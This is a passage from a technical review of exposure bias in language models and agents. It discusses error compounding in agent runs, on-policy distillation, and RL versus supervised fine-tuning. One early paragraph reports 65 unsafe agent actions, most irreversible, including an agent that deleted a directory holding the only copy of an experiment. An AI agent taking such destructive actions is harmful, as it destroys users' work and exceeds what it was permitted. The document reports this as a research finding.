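Rahman and colleagues write that a wrong step "makes the next roughly 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong". Their figures show a correlation, and a large correlation can arise even if no step affects the next.

In a hypothetical set of runs, 95% are on easy tasks, where the agent gets 1% of steps wrong, and 5% are on hard tasks, where it gets half of them wrong. Errors within each run are independent, but a wrong step is more likely than a correct one to come from a hard task. Across all the runs, the next step is therefore wrong 37% of the time after a wrong step and 2.3% of the time after a correct one. The ratio is 16, higher than either of the real ratios, even though no error causes another.

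The labeling method can add to the effect. The most common mistake was choosing a high-level strategy that couldn't solve the task. An agent that spends six steps on such a strategy has made one bad decision, but six steps in a row may be labeled as mistakes.

Errors also cause other errors, often through the environment. If an agent installs the wrong version of a program, commands that would have worked now fail. Rahman and colleagues had language models classify each mistake as new or a consequence of an earlier one. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Invalid commands and repeated actions were mostly consequences, while faulty reasoning and false assumptions about the available tools were more often the source.

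If an agent breaks an installation, an expert who took over would face the same broken installation, so this damage is different from exposure bias. The two can occur together, since a failed command changes the computer and also leaves an error in the context, but ordinary run logs don't separate their effects.

Agents can do permanent damage. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, including those scored as solved, and 75% of those actions were irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Better training on flawed prefixes might make an agent more careful, but it wouldn't make the deleted data recoverable.

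### How feedback rescues an agent

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between 72% and 19% in the last row of the table to feedback. In software, a failing test or an error report reveals the fault, and a passing test confirms the repair. On TerminalBench, agents had less of this feedback, so they often knew something was wrong but didn't find a fix that worked. The difference does not seem to come from agents noticing their mistakes more often in software, because the software agents' own reasoning missed the mistake in 76% of cases, whereas the computer-use agents usually noticed.

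The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. The tasks also differ in difficulty, and developers may have given their models more practice at repairing code. The figures do show that language-model agents have no single recovery rate, since agents with a similar origin can recover most of the time in one setting and rarely in another. The pattern also held across the four software frameworks used to run the agents, with recovery rates differing by task.

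Agents caught their mistake in only about one run in seven when nothing in the environment was visibly broken. Lin, Wang and colleagues show what this looks like with newer models in *ASIWorld* (October 2026). They had 14 models play a game of the same name for seven hours each, controlling characters that had to find food, make tools, build a shelter and fight.

Nearly every model eventually recovered when the game reported a problem. All the characters that ran out of food later fed themselves, and every model that tried to build on an unsuitable site later found a good one. But recovery could be very inefficient, as when MiMo-V2.6-Pro had 468 building attempts rejected before it succeeded.

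The same models did much worse when no error message prompted them. Five completed all 37 pieces of the shelter, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra then moved on without fitting a lock to the door. The lock needed only two pieces of wood and one of stone, and its instructions were on the same page as the shelter's. Twelve of the 14 models filled at most two of their character's five equipment slots, and so went into dungeons badly prepared. Each model played only once, so their ranking means little, but the contrast between reported errors and omissions that triggered no error message appears across the whole group.

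The steps before the forgotten lock were correct, and the model stopped once the main counter reached 37 out of 37, so this wasn't a compounding error. Training a model on its own mistakes might not help here, because the context contained no mistake for it to respond to.

Small models recover much less often. Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, also from October, examined Qwen3-8B on two tests of tool use over several turns, with a stronger model as the judge. The agent made at least one error in 84% of its runs, and it later fixed only 19% of its wrong steps. Studies of recovery use such different definitions that their figures are hard to compare:

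| Study | Agents and tasks | What counted as recovery | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Various models, software | Solved the task after a mistake | 72% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Various models, command line | Solved the task after a mistake | 19% |
| Li and Cai | Qwen3-8B, BFCL-v3 | Corrected every error in the run | 18% |
| Li and Cai | Qwen3-8B, τ²-bench | Corrected every error in the run | 3% |
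| Lin and colleagues | 14 recent models, survival game | Eventually overcame a reported problem | Nearly always |

Li and Cai also cite ReflecTool-Bench, a benchmark on which agents were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognizing errors from outside. Exposure bias could explain that difference. Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is that a model that makes an error because it misunderstood the task will probably miss the error for the same reason.

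A separate checker can get around this. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout to find the mistakes in a run. When Scout chose among several runs by the same agent, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench. Since the agent itself hadn't changed, at least on Terminal-Bench it could do many of the tasks it had failed in a single run.

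### Where long tasks break

As tasks get longer, they also change in kind. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in a controlled way to find the point at which agents fail. They measured a task's length by the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it, so a short task still counted as short if an agent repeated a failed command 50 times. They made tasks longer by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks into one.

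One study collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. A language model sorted the failures into seven categories, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 40 runs. Planning and memory failures came to dominate as the tasks got longer. In a typical planning failure, an agent deletes a backup before it has finished copying the data. Memory failures include forgetting a condition the user set at the start.

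The category closest to exposure bias, in which earlier mistakes accumulate, was separate from both, but the categories can overlap. A bad plan may lead to a series of mistakes, and an agent may forget a condition partly because its context is full of failed attempts.

Wang and colleagues say that even a small error rate per step compounds over a long task, but compounding doesn't explain one of their examples. They describe a robot agent that reliably moves a single block but fails completely when the task takes three steps. If it succeeded 90% of the time on each step and errors were independent, it would complete all three steps 73% of the time. For that rate to fall below 5%, its success rate on each step would have to be below 37%, which is not reliable. The longer task must require something new, such as putting the steps in the right order.

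This resembles the star-graph failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan found, where the model could follow a path but had never learned to choose one. An agent that can't plan will fail even if it has made no earlier mistakes.

### How much of this is exposure bias?

The usual account of exposure bias, in which earlier errors cause later ones, can't explain the first mistake in a run. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, that mistake was most often a reasoning or planning error (46%). Exposure bias could still help to explain why the agent didn't recover, but the agent may instead not have noticed the mistake, not have known how to fix it, or have done something irreversible.

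About 43% of the failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point. Exposure bias could contribute to such a decline without leaving an obvious mistake for an annotator to mark. A task that was too hard from the beginning could do the same, and we can't tell from the labels which it was.

Sinha and colleagues estimate that self-conditioning accounts for 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark. These figures are better read as a rough upper limit, because an agent can repeat a mistake for other reasons.

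Experiments that change the record are more informative, but few exist. In *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, deleting the wrong passages from flawed prefixes prevented about one in seven of the search system's failures. That system had learned only from correct prefixes, which should make it more vulnerable to flawed ones than an agent that has practiced on its own attempts. In Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment, where the error remained in the environment, rewriting the record didn't help.

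The best available figure for the harm done by a model's own mistakes in its context is one in seven, which comes from a search system choosing its next passage. It would be wrong to apply that figure to coding agents or week-long tasks. But exposure bias looks like a secondary cause of agent failure, given this figure and the large effects of feedback, planning and task difficulty.

Researchers could measure the effect of an agent's own record directly by stopping the agent just after a mistake, copying the state of its computer, and letting the same model continue from two different histories. One history would be the agent's own record, and the other would be an equally informative account of the situation, including the damage, written as a handover from a competent colleague. Any difference in success would come from the record, because the damage and the remaining work would be identical.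 Repeating this over a representative set of failed runs would show what share of failures is due to the record, which the present evidence can't show.

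## Does it help when a stronger model corrects the learner's own text?

Correction from a stronger model usually helps. In the closest study to a controlled comparison, small models scored about 1 to 4 points higher when a larger model also guided them on text they had written, but each training step took about ten times as long. Other studies report bigger gains, but most changed the loss function or the teacher along with the prefixes. The larger model's guidance also gets worse as the learner's text gets longer.

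### How on-policy distillation works

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to match the next-token probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. In the standard version, both models read texts that a person or the teacher wrote, so the student learns by teacher forcing. On-policy distillation uses the student's own text:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and, at every position, gives its probabilities for the next token after what the student has written so far.
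3. The training program measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position.
4. It adjusts the student's parameters to bring the two closer.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

Let p be the teacher's probabilities, q the student's, and D a measure of the distance between them. For a text y, the loss adds up the distance at every position:

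loss(y) = Σ D(p(· | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), q(· | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

Standard distillation averages this loss over a fixed set of texts, and on-policy distillation averages it over texts sampled from the student. If the teacher and D stay the same, only the prefixes differ, so comparing the two methods is the cleanest available test of exposure bias.

Training on a teacher's corrections also avoids the wrong targets of scheduled sampling, because the teacher predicts what should follow the student's own words, as the expert does in DAgger.

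### Why the choice of divergence matters

Standard distillation usually minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(p‖q), which averages over the teacher's probabilities. Many on-policy methods minimize the reverse KL divergence, KL(q‖p), which averages over the student's. Both would produce the same student if it could copy the teacher perfectly. But *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that a student rarely can when it is much smaller than the teacher and the vocabulary is large.

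For example, suppose the teacher gives two good tokens a probability of 0.499 each and a bad one 0.002. The student is too small to match this, and training has to choose between two imperfect versions of it:

| Student's probabilities (good, good, bad) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.34 | 1.25 |
| 0.98, 0.018, 0.002 | 1.32 | 0.60 |

Forward KL selects the student that covers both good tokens, even though it writes the bad one 30% of the time, while reverse KL selects the student that almost always writes the same good token. Switching to reverse KL can therefore make a student's text cleaner but less varied, even if every training prefix comes from the teacher. If a study changes the divergence and the prefixes together, we can't tell which change helped.

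### The first studies

In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) introduced generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), which treats the source of the training text and the divergence as separate settings. Their students had 77 to 800 million parameters and their teacher about 3 billion, and all had already had supervised fine-tuning on the task. On-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much as older distillation methods did on summarization, 1.9 times as much on arithmetic and 1.7 times as much on translation.

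On summarization and arithmetic, they used forward KL for on-policy training, as in standard distillation, so those results come close to the clean test. On translation, they used a different divergence. In all three tasks, the standard method also reused a fixed set of answers while the on-policy student kept writing new ones, and more varied training text might help no matter who wrote it. A stricter comparison would have had the teacher write new answers throughout training too.

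*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) combined student-written text with reverse KL. It reports less exposure bias and better long texts than standard distillation, but it changed both the training text and the divergence, so the gains can't be attributed to either one alone. *LLMR* (2024), using the teacher as the oracle, found high excess accumulated error for methods based on either forward or reverse KL, so reverse KL doesn't reliably remove exposure bias.

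*DistillLens* compares several of these methods on a GPT-2 student with 120 million parameters. The scores are averages of ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference answers:

| Method | Training text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Fixed | 17.2 |
| Reverse KL | Fixed | 17.6 |
| GKD | Student's own | 17.5 |
| MiniLLM | Student's own | 21.3 |
| DistillLens | Fixed | 21.1 |

GKD gained very little from training on the student's own text, so such training alone probably doesn't explain MiniLLM's large gain. DistillLens, which also matches the models' internal layers, did nearly as well as MiniLLM without using student-written text. It also had less exposure bias than standard distillation, so a student can evidently become better at continuing its own text without training on it.

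### The Thinking Machines report

On-policy distillation has since become common in training reasoning models. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites its use in Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, as well as the October 2025 report by Thinking Machines.

Thinking Machines started with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after being trained on 400,000 prompts with written solutions. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, with this model as the student and a stronger model as the teacher, raised the score to 70%. For each token the student wrote, the loss was the student's log probability minus the teacher's, which on average equals the reverse KL divergence.

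The company estimated that reaching 70% by training on more written solutions would take about 2 million prompts. That would require 9 times as much computation as on-policy distillation if the solutions already existed, and about 30 times as much if a teacher had to write them first. Both ratios are extrapolations, since nobody ran the larger training.

The comparison also changed three things at once. The written solutions came from QwQ-32B, while on-policy distillation used Qwen3-8B as the teacher, reverse KL as the loss, and the student's own text as prefixes. The report is good evidence that the method as a whole is efficient, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the prefixes.

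### A closer comparison

*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* comes closer to isolating the prefixes. It compares standard and on-policy distillation for four pairs of models, with the same teacher and the same number of passes through the data, and describes the on-policy version as changing only the prefixes. The scores are averages over four benchmarks, and the last column shows the paper's own method, which mixes two kinds of label:

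| Teacher and student | Standard | On-policy | Standard with mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 3B (reasoning) | 51.9 | 52.8 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3, 8B to 1B (reasoning) | 23.3 | 27.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B to 1.5B (code) | 53.1 | 55.6 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B to 1.3B (code) | 46.8 | 49.5 | 48.0 |

On-policy training helped in every case, by 0.9 to 4.1 points. It helped least where the student was closest in size to its teacher. Only about 30% of the on-policy training text came from the student, so a larger share might have increased or reduced the gain.

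For the first pair, an on-policy step took 148 seconds and a standard step took 14, mainly because the student had to write its answers one token at a time. This doesn't contradict the result from Thinking Machines, which counted the total computation needed to reach a given score. Training with slower steps can still take less computation overall if it needs far fewer of them.

*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* tests the same idea on a smaller scale. It adds a single token to a prefix from the data and trains the student to match the teacher's prediction of the next token. Taking the added token from the student works better than taking it from the teacher. Both versions use the same loss, so this one-token difference in the prefix seems to matter.

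### Which mistakes matter most?

Training on a mix of soft and hard labels (last column of the table) came close to the on-policy results without any student-written text. A soft label is the teacher's full set of probabilities for the next token, and a hard label is one token sampled from them. Adding hard labels helped even though, with forward KL and unlimited data, both kinds lead to the same best student. However, it worsened the student's match to the teacher on teacher-written prefixes.

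The paper defines exposure bias as the student's loss on its own prefixes minus its loss on the teacher's. Hard labels raised the loss on the teacher's prefixes, but reduced exposure bias by more. To explain this, the researchers proved a bound that weights each deviation from the teacher by its consequences:

exposure bias ≤ average over teacher prefixes of [Σ κ(a) × |q(a) − p(a)| + C × (Σ |q(a) − p(a)|)²]

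The sums run over every possible next token a, and C is a constant. κ(a) is the increase in the student's loss when a follows the prefix and the teacher writes the rest, compared with when the teacher chooses that token too. If the student gives a token 0.05 too much probability, this adds 0.2 to the first sum when κ is 4, but only 0.002 when κ is 0.04.

Positions with high κ are called bridges, and positions with low κ are called gardens. At a bridge, the next token has to be exactly right, as with a plus or minus sign in a calculation. In a garden, several choices work equally well, such as "excellent" or "great". Hard labels make the student concentrate its probability on few tokens, which helps at bridges, while soft labels preserve variety in gardens.

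This explanation is plausible, but κ measures disagreement between student and teacher, not whether the text is correct. If both models continue a calculation the same way after a wrong sign, κ can be low even though the answer is wrong. Lowering an upper bound also doesn't guarantee less exposure bias.

Nobody can compute κ exactly for a real language model, so the researchers tested the theory on tiny models with a vocabulary of 64 tokens. On an artificial mathematics task, exposure bias was 0.148 with soft labels, 0.032 with hard labels and 0.026 with both.

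For the real models, they also tried entropy regularization, which changes the training targets but treats bridges and gardens alike. Depending on the pair of models, it achieved between half and all of the gain from the best version of their method. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from general regularization, as Schmidt suspected of earlier cures for exposure bias.

### Can the teacher handle the student's mistakes?

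On-policy distillation relies on the teacher to give useful corrections after the student makes a mistake. But the teacher wasn't trained on the student's text. *Backtracking When It Strays* calls this problem reversed exposure bias and tests for it with Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b as teachers and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the student.

In one measurement, the teacher consistently gave the tokens in the student's text a lower probability than the student did. A model's own samples have, on average, at least as high a log probability under that model as under any other, so this gap doesn't show that the teacher was unreliable. The average difference in log probability is KL(q‖p), where q is the student's distribution and p is the teacher's, and it can't be negative.

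The other measurement compared each model's next-token predictions after student-written text with its predictions after teacher-written text. For both models, the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions grew as the texts got longer. This is also weak evidence, because two correct solutions to the same problem also diverge. Comparing two solutions by the same teacher would have shown how much divergence is normal.

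*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests this more directly. The researchers had a teacher with 4 billion parameters finish solutions begun by a student with 0.6 billion. As the student's part got longer, the teacher's accuracy fell quickly towards the student's low level. The teacher could have rejected the student's work and started again, but evidently it seldom did so successfully. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave reasoning models a wrong draft.

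A teacher model can give poor feedback even when the student's text doesn't confuse it. Thinking Machines shows a student's answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which the student treated as plain arithmetic, ignoring that ice melts. The teacher gave low probabilities to the words that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text. The student can learn from these scores not to start that line of reasoning, but not how to abandon it once it has started.

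A stronger teacher can also be harder to learn from. In the position-bias study, a 4-billion-parameter student averaged 52.0% after ten steps with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and 54.0% with a 4-billion-parameter one, but by the end of training the larger teacher had produced the better student, at 55.3% against 54.3%. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the two models need compatible ways of thinking, and that the teacher must have abilities the student hasn't already encountered in training. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, still say it is unclear when the teacher's token-by-token signal helps and when it harms.

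### Going back to before the mistake

The remedy in *Backtracking When It Strays* lets the student learn from its mistakes without making the teacher continue from them:

1. The student writes a solution one reasoning step at a time.
2. The teacher scores each step by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the step's tokens. A step with two tokens at 0.5 and 0.02 scores 0.1.
3. If the score falls below a threshold, the student stops. The threshold is lower where the teacher is uncertain, since several continuations may be reasonable there.
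4. The program looks back for the step where the score dropped most sharply, provided that the step before it was acceptable.
5. The teacher writes a correct continuation from just before that drop.
6. The training text consists of the student's attempt, including the mistake, then a word such as "However", and then the teacher's continuation.

With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the student averaged 66.6% on mathematics problems, compared with 52.8% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. With gpt-oss-120b, the averages were 77.6% and 68.3%.

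The best evidence about exposure bias comes from a version that left the student's mistake out of the training text. Accuracy fell from 34.2% to 32.1% on AIME 2024, from 31.7% to 29.6% on AIME 2025 and from 85.6% to 83.6% on the larger MATH500 problem set. Including the mistake therefore seems to help, but only slightly. The difference on each AIME test is five answers out of 240, based on eight answers to each of 30 problems.

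The researchers also compared backtracking with Fu and colleagues' version of on-policy distillation, using an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student. On AIME 2025, supervised fine-tuning reached 21.3%, on-policy distillation 30.4% and backtracking 31.7%. On MATH500, the figures were 69.0%, 79.2% and 79.0%. Backtracking did not do much better than on-policy distillation, which suggests that the teacher's unreliability was not a serious obstacle here. Backtracking's clearer advantage is that it needs less computation and memory.

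### Why the start of an answer matters most

The position-bias study also tested which parts of the student's text are worth correcting. Training on only the first 30% of each answer worked about as well as training on all of it, while training on only the last 30% taught the student almost nothing.

This result is surprising if the main benefit comes from learning to recover from accumulated errors, because most of those errors should be in the later part. One explanation is that the teacher performs poorly on long prefixes written by the student. Another is that the early tokens often determine how the student approaches the problem, so correcting them also improves the text that follows. In either case, on-policy distillation seems to work mainly by preventing mistakes and to have much less effect on what the student does after making one.

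The study doesn't test training on only the first 30% of teacher-written answers, so it doesn't show whether the early prefixes have to be the student's own. If that training worked equally well, the benefit would come from concentrating on the start of the answer and would have little to do with exposure bias.

Based on this finding, the researchers gave early tokens more weight. A token's weight starts at 1.5 and falls towards 1 as disagreements between student and teacher add up, so it falls sooner in an answer that goes wrong early. This raised average scores by 0.9 to 1.9 points at the end of training. The 6.9-point improvement on AIME 2025 reported in the abstract was measured after only ten training steps, and it had shrunk to 1.7 points by the end.

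## Does reinforcement learning repair what supervised fine-tuning gets wrong?

Reinforcement learning (RL) only partly repairs what supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gets wrong. RL often produces a better model, partly because the model practices on its own text. But RL changes several other things too, and in some experiments SFT caught up once researchers used more or better-chosen training text. The clearest evidence that exposure bias is a real problem comes from attempts to teach models to correct themselves. SFT taught a model to fix the mistakes in its training data but not the ones it made itself, and ordinary RL didn't solve that problem either.

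### Four changes at once

The usual claim is that SFT leaves a model with exposure bias and that RL removes it by training on the model's own output. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes on-policy learning as a way to improve behavior on the prefixes a model actually reaches. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) explicitly links this to exposure bias, using "state" to mean the prompt plus the text so far.

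Most of the RL in the studies below is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a descendant of REINFORCE. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, often eight, and a program checks the results. Each answer then gets

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

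Compared with SFT on solutions that someone else wrote, this changes four things:

| What RL changes | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| The text comes from the current model | The same objective on fresh samples and on older or borrowed text |
| A checker scores each answer | The same sampling with a reward that ignores correctness |
| Wrong answers become less likely | The same samples with the wrong answers left out |
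| Problems the model always or never solves drop out | SFT on only the problems RL would learn from |

Only the first change bears directly on exposure bias, and even there the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the prefixes, because a model that trains on its own answers supplies the targets too. On-policy distillation separates the two better, because the model supplies the prefixes and a teacher supplies the targets.

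### Does SFT only memorize?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025), the best-known statement of the claim, reported that models trained with SFT tend to memorize their training data, while those trained with RL generalize to problems outside it.

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, found that reinforcement learning generalized across languages much better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems in one language and tested it in ten. After training in German, the model averaged 71.5% with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and 46.3% with SFT, compared with 31.8% before training. After training in English, the averages were 62.7% and 45.2%.

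All four changes happened together here, so the gap can't be credited to any one of them. SFT on English solutions also did little for English itself, raising the score only from 63.4% to 64.7%, while RL raised it to 85.8%. That looks more like learning very little from the solutions than like memorizing them without generalizing.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, suspected that earlier comparisons had given SFT too little data. RL had trained on eight answers to each problem, and SFT on one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning, where RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. They then gave SFT increasing amounts of text:

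| What they matched to RL | Training answers | Reasoning outside mathematics, compared with RL |
|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | About 15,000 | Worse |
| Number of correct answers | About 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| Number of answers, right or wrong | About 138,000 | As good or better |

The largest set included about 98,000 answers with a wrong final result. SFT trained the model to imitate these too, and they still helped, perhaps because many of their intermediate steps were correct. Larger sets also covered more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, which Hou and colleagues think is the main reason models trained on them generalized better.

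The best mixture, which beat RL, took 90% of its text from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B. So the experiment shows that SFT can pass on what RL achieved, but not that ordinary expert solutions would have achieved it. With one answer per problem, text from the RL-trained model also led to better general reasoning than text from Qwen3-14B. The RL-trained model started as the same model the researchers were fine-tuning, so its text was probably closer to what that model would write. This fits the idea that a model learns better from such text.

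Part of the original gap may have nothing to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the RL-trained model scored 45.7% and the model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1%. Random guessing would average at least 10%, so the fine-tuned model was probably failing to give its answers in the form the test expected.

### The same problems and the same checker

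A stricter comparison uses rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model writes many answers, a program discards the wrong ones, and SFT trains the same model on the rest. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared this method with GRPO on an artificial counting task, using Qwen3-4B-Base. To avoid favoring GRPO, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for fine-tuning on each set of problems and only one for GRPO.

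These are the results after training on 73 problems that the model could solve some of the time:

| Training | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers, sampled once | 66.9% |
| The same, with new samples in each of three rounds | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 77.8% |

The choice of problems doesn't explain GRPO's lead. Chaudhry got the 73 problems by removing from a set of 100 those that would give GRPO nothing to learn from. Supervised fine-tuning on all 100 gave 69.6%, only slightly better than on the 73.

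Training on the model's own text is not enough by itself either. When Chaudhry ran GRPO with a random reward, accuracy fell to 47.7%. With a reward for stating an answer in the right format, correct or not, accuracy was 63.7%. Each result comes from a single run, but both models trained on their own output as much as the successful ones did. Kiegeland and Kreutzer likewise found no gain from a constant reward in translation.

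Refreshing the samples recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points that separated one round of fine-tuning from GRPO. This is the part of the gap most closely tied to training on the model's current text, and it may understate that effect because the samples changed only three times, compared with 300 in GRPO. The other 7.7 points could also come from the wrong answers or from the balance of the data. Easy problems produce more correct answers, so they dominate what the filter keeps. In the set of 100 problems, only 595 of the 7,961 answers used for fine-tuning came from hard problems, where GRPO made most of its gain.

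The original model solved 98% of a sample of test problems at least once in 64 attempts, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. RL therefore made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. We can't tell from the scores whether the trained model made fewer first mistakes or recovered from more of them.

### How fresh must the text be?

In one setting, RL reduces almost exactly to SFT on the model's own answers. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, wanted to shorten the reasoning that models write before they answer. They simplified GRPO as follows:

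1. Remove the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.
2. Use the raw reward in place of the advantage, so that each answer changes the parameters by reward × ∇ log p(answer).
3. Set the reward to 1 if the answer is correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens, and to 0 otherwise.

Rejected answers then have no effect, and each accepted answer contributes ∇ log p(answer), which is the SFT update. With a small correction for differences in length, this method cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average output from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy went from 59.0% to 59.9%.

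Zhao and colleagues also tested whether fresh text mattered. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write enough answers for 50 training steps in advance, trained it on that fixed set, and repeated this seven times, keeping the filter and the objective the same. The answers became only modestly shorter, and accuracy fell substantially.

This comparison isolates the effect of freshness well, but exposure bias probably doesn't explain the result, because a model from at most 50 steps earlier should make much the same mistakes as the current one. A more likely cause is that training on fresh samples stops by itself once nearly every answer passes the filter, since the updates then cancel out on average, as they do with a constant reward. A fixed set keeps pulling the model toward the particular answers it contains.

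### Can a model's own samples add information?

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why training a model on its own output should help at all. They studied learning from preferences, where people compare two summaries of the same text and choose the better one. An offline method trains the model directly on these comparisons. An online method first uses them to train a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer. The language model then writes new summaries, and the reward model ranks them.

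All the reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the comparisons, and the new summaries add no human judgments. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, training through a reward model can lose information from the comparisons but can't create any. Swamy and colleagues proved that this method and training directly on the comparisons would produce the same model if training were perfect and the reward model and language model could represent the same set of preferences.

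In their experiments, online training still did better, with a win rate about 10 to 12 points higher when GPT-4o was the judge. Both methods used the same starting model, comparisons and training algorithm. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each text, and training used the best and worst.

They then tested several explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
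| Online training stays closer to the original model | Apply the same restriction to both methods | Online still won |
| Extra samples make good solutions easier to find | Nearly triple the number of prompts | Almost no further gain |
| Reward models benefit more from varied data | Use summaries from only one model | An online round after offline training still helped |
| Judging a summary is easier than writing one | Remove that difference | The online advantage nearly or completely disappeared |

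They also found that reward models judged unfamiliar summaries better than the offline model did. But the reward models were already better on familiar ones, so this result did not explain the original difference.

Swamy and colleagues favor the last explanation in the table. If a simple rule can recognize a good summary, the reward model can learn it from fewer examples than it would take to learn to write well. RL then has to search only among ways of writing that score well under a simple rule. To make writing no harder than judging, they first limited summaries to two words, and the online advantage shrank to about 1 point. Online training gained nothing when they then scored full-length summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference. A judge would need to know each reference to apply that score, and anyone who knew the reference could copy it.

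The two-word test can't distinguish their explanation from exposure bias, because a mistake in a two-word summary has almost no later text to affect. The ROUGE-L test is stronger evidence against exposure bias, since those summaries were long enough for mistakes to matter. But a reward model without access to the references would rank new summaries badly, and training on bad feedback wouldn't help even if exposure bias were severe.

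Another result gives some support to training on the model's own text. The advantage of online training disappeared when the offline comparisons also consisted of the starting model's own summaries, with one round of online training doing no better than offline training. However, that round also used less direct judgments than the offline method.

The argument about information is correct, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the original worry was that an imperfect model would be least accurate on prefixes it hadn't trained on, not that it lacked information about what people prefer. Training on its own text can improve the model's accuracy on those prefixes without adding any human judgments. Swamy and colleagues also doubt that models learn to recover from mistakes, because a language model can add tokens but can't delete them. Their doubt is reasonable for a short summary, but a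 reasoning model can write that a step was wrong and try again.

### Why RL forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that training on a new task caused much less catastrophic forgetting of older skills with RL than with SFT, even when both did equally well on the new task. They then crossed two of the changes that RL makes, using Qwen2.5-3B and a set of science questions:

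| | Learns only from correct answers | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Answers from elsewhere | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

It mattered whose answers the model learned from, but the wrong answers, which Lai and colleagues (2025) had credited, made little difference. Some similarity between GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce is expected, because the average reward that GRPO subtracts, like any baseline, doesn't change the average update when the samples come from the current model. Apart from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the two methods move the model in the same direction on average.

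Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's probabilities on the new task, as measured by KL divergence. They explain this with a toy task in which a network sees a handwritten digit and has to give any digit of the same parity (even or odd). Suppose the image shows a 4, and the network says "4" with probability 0.6, "2" with probability 0.1 and an odd digit with probability 0.3. RL tends to remove the odd answers and keep the proportions of the rest, which gives "4" a probability of 0.86 and "2" 0.14. The KL divergence from the original probabilities is −log 0.7, or 0.36. If the SFT labels always say "2", the network becomes just as accurate, but the divergence is −log 0.1, or 2.3.

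When the researchers chose SFT labels that kept this divergence as small as possible, SFT forgot even less than RL. So a model can forget less without training on its own fresh samples, as long as the training text is close to what it would have written.

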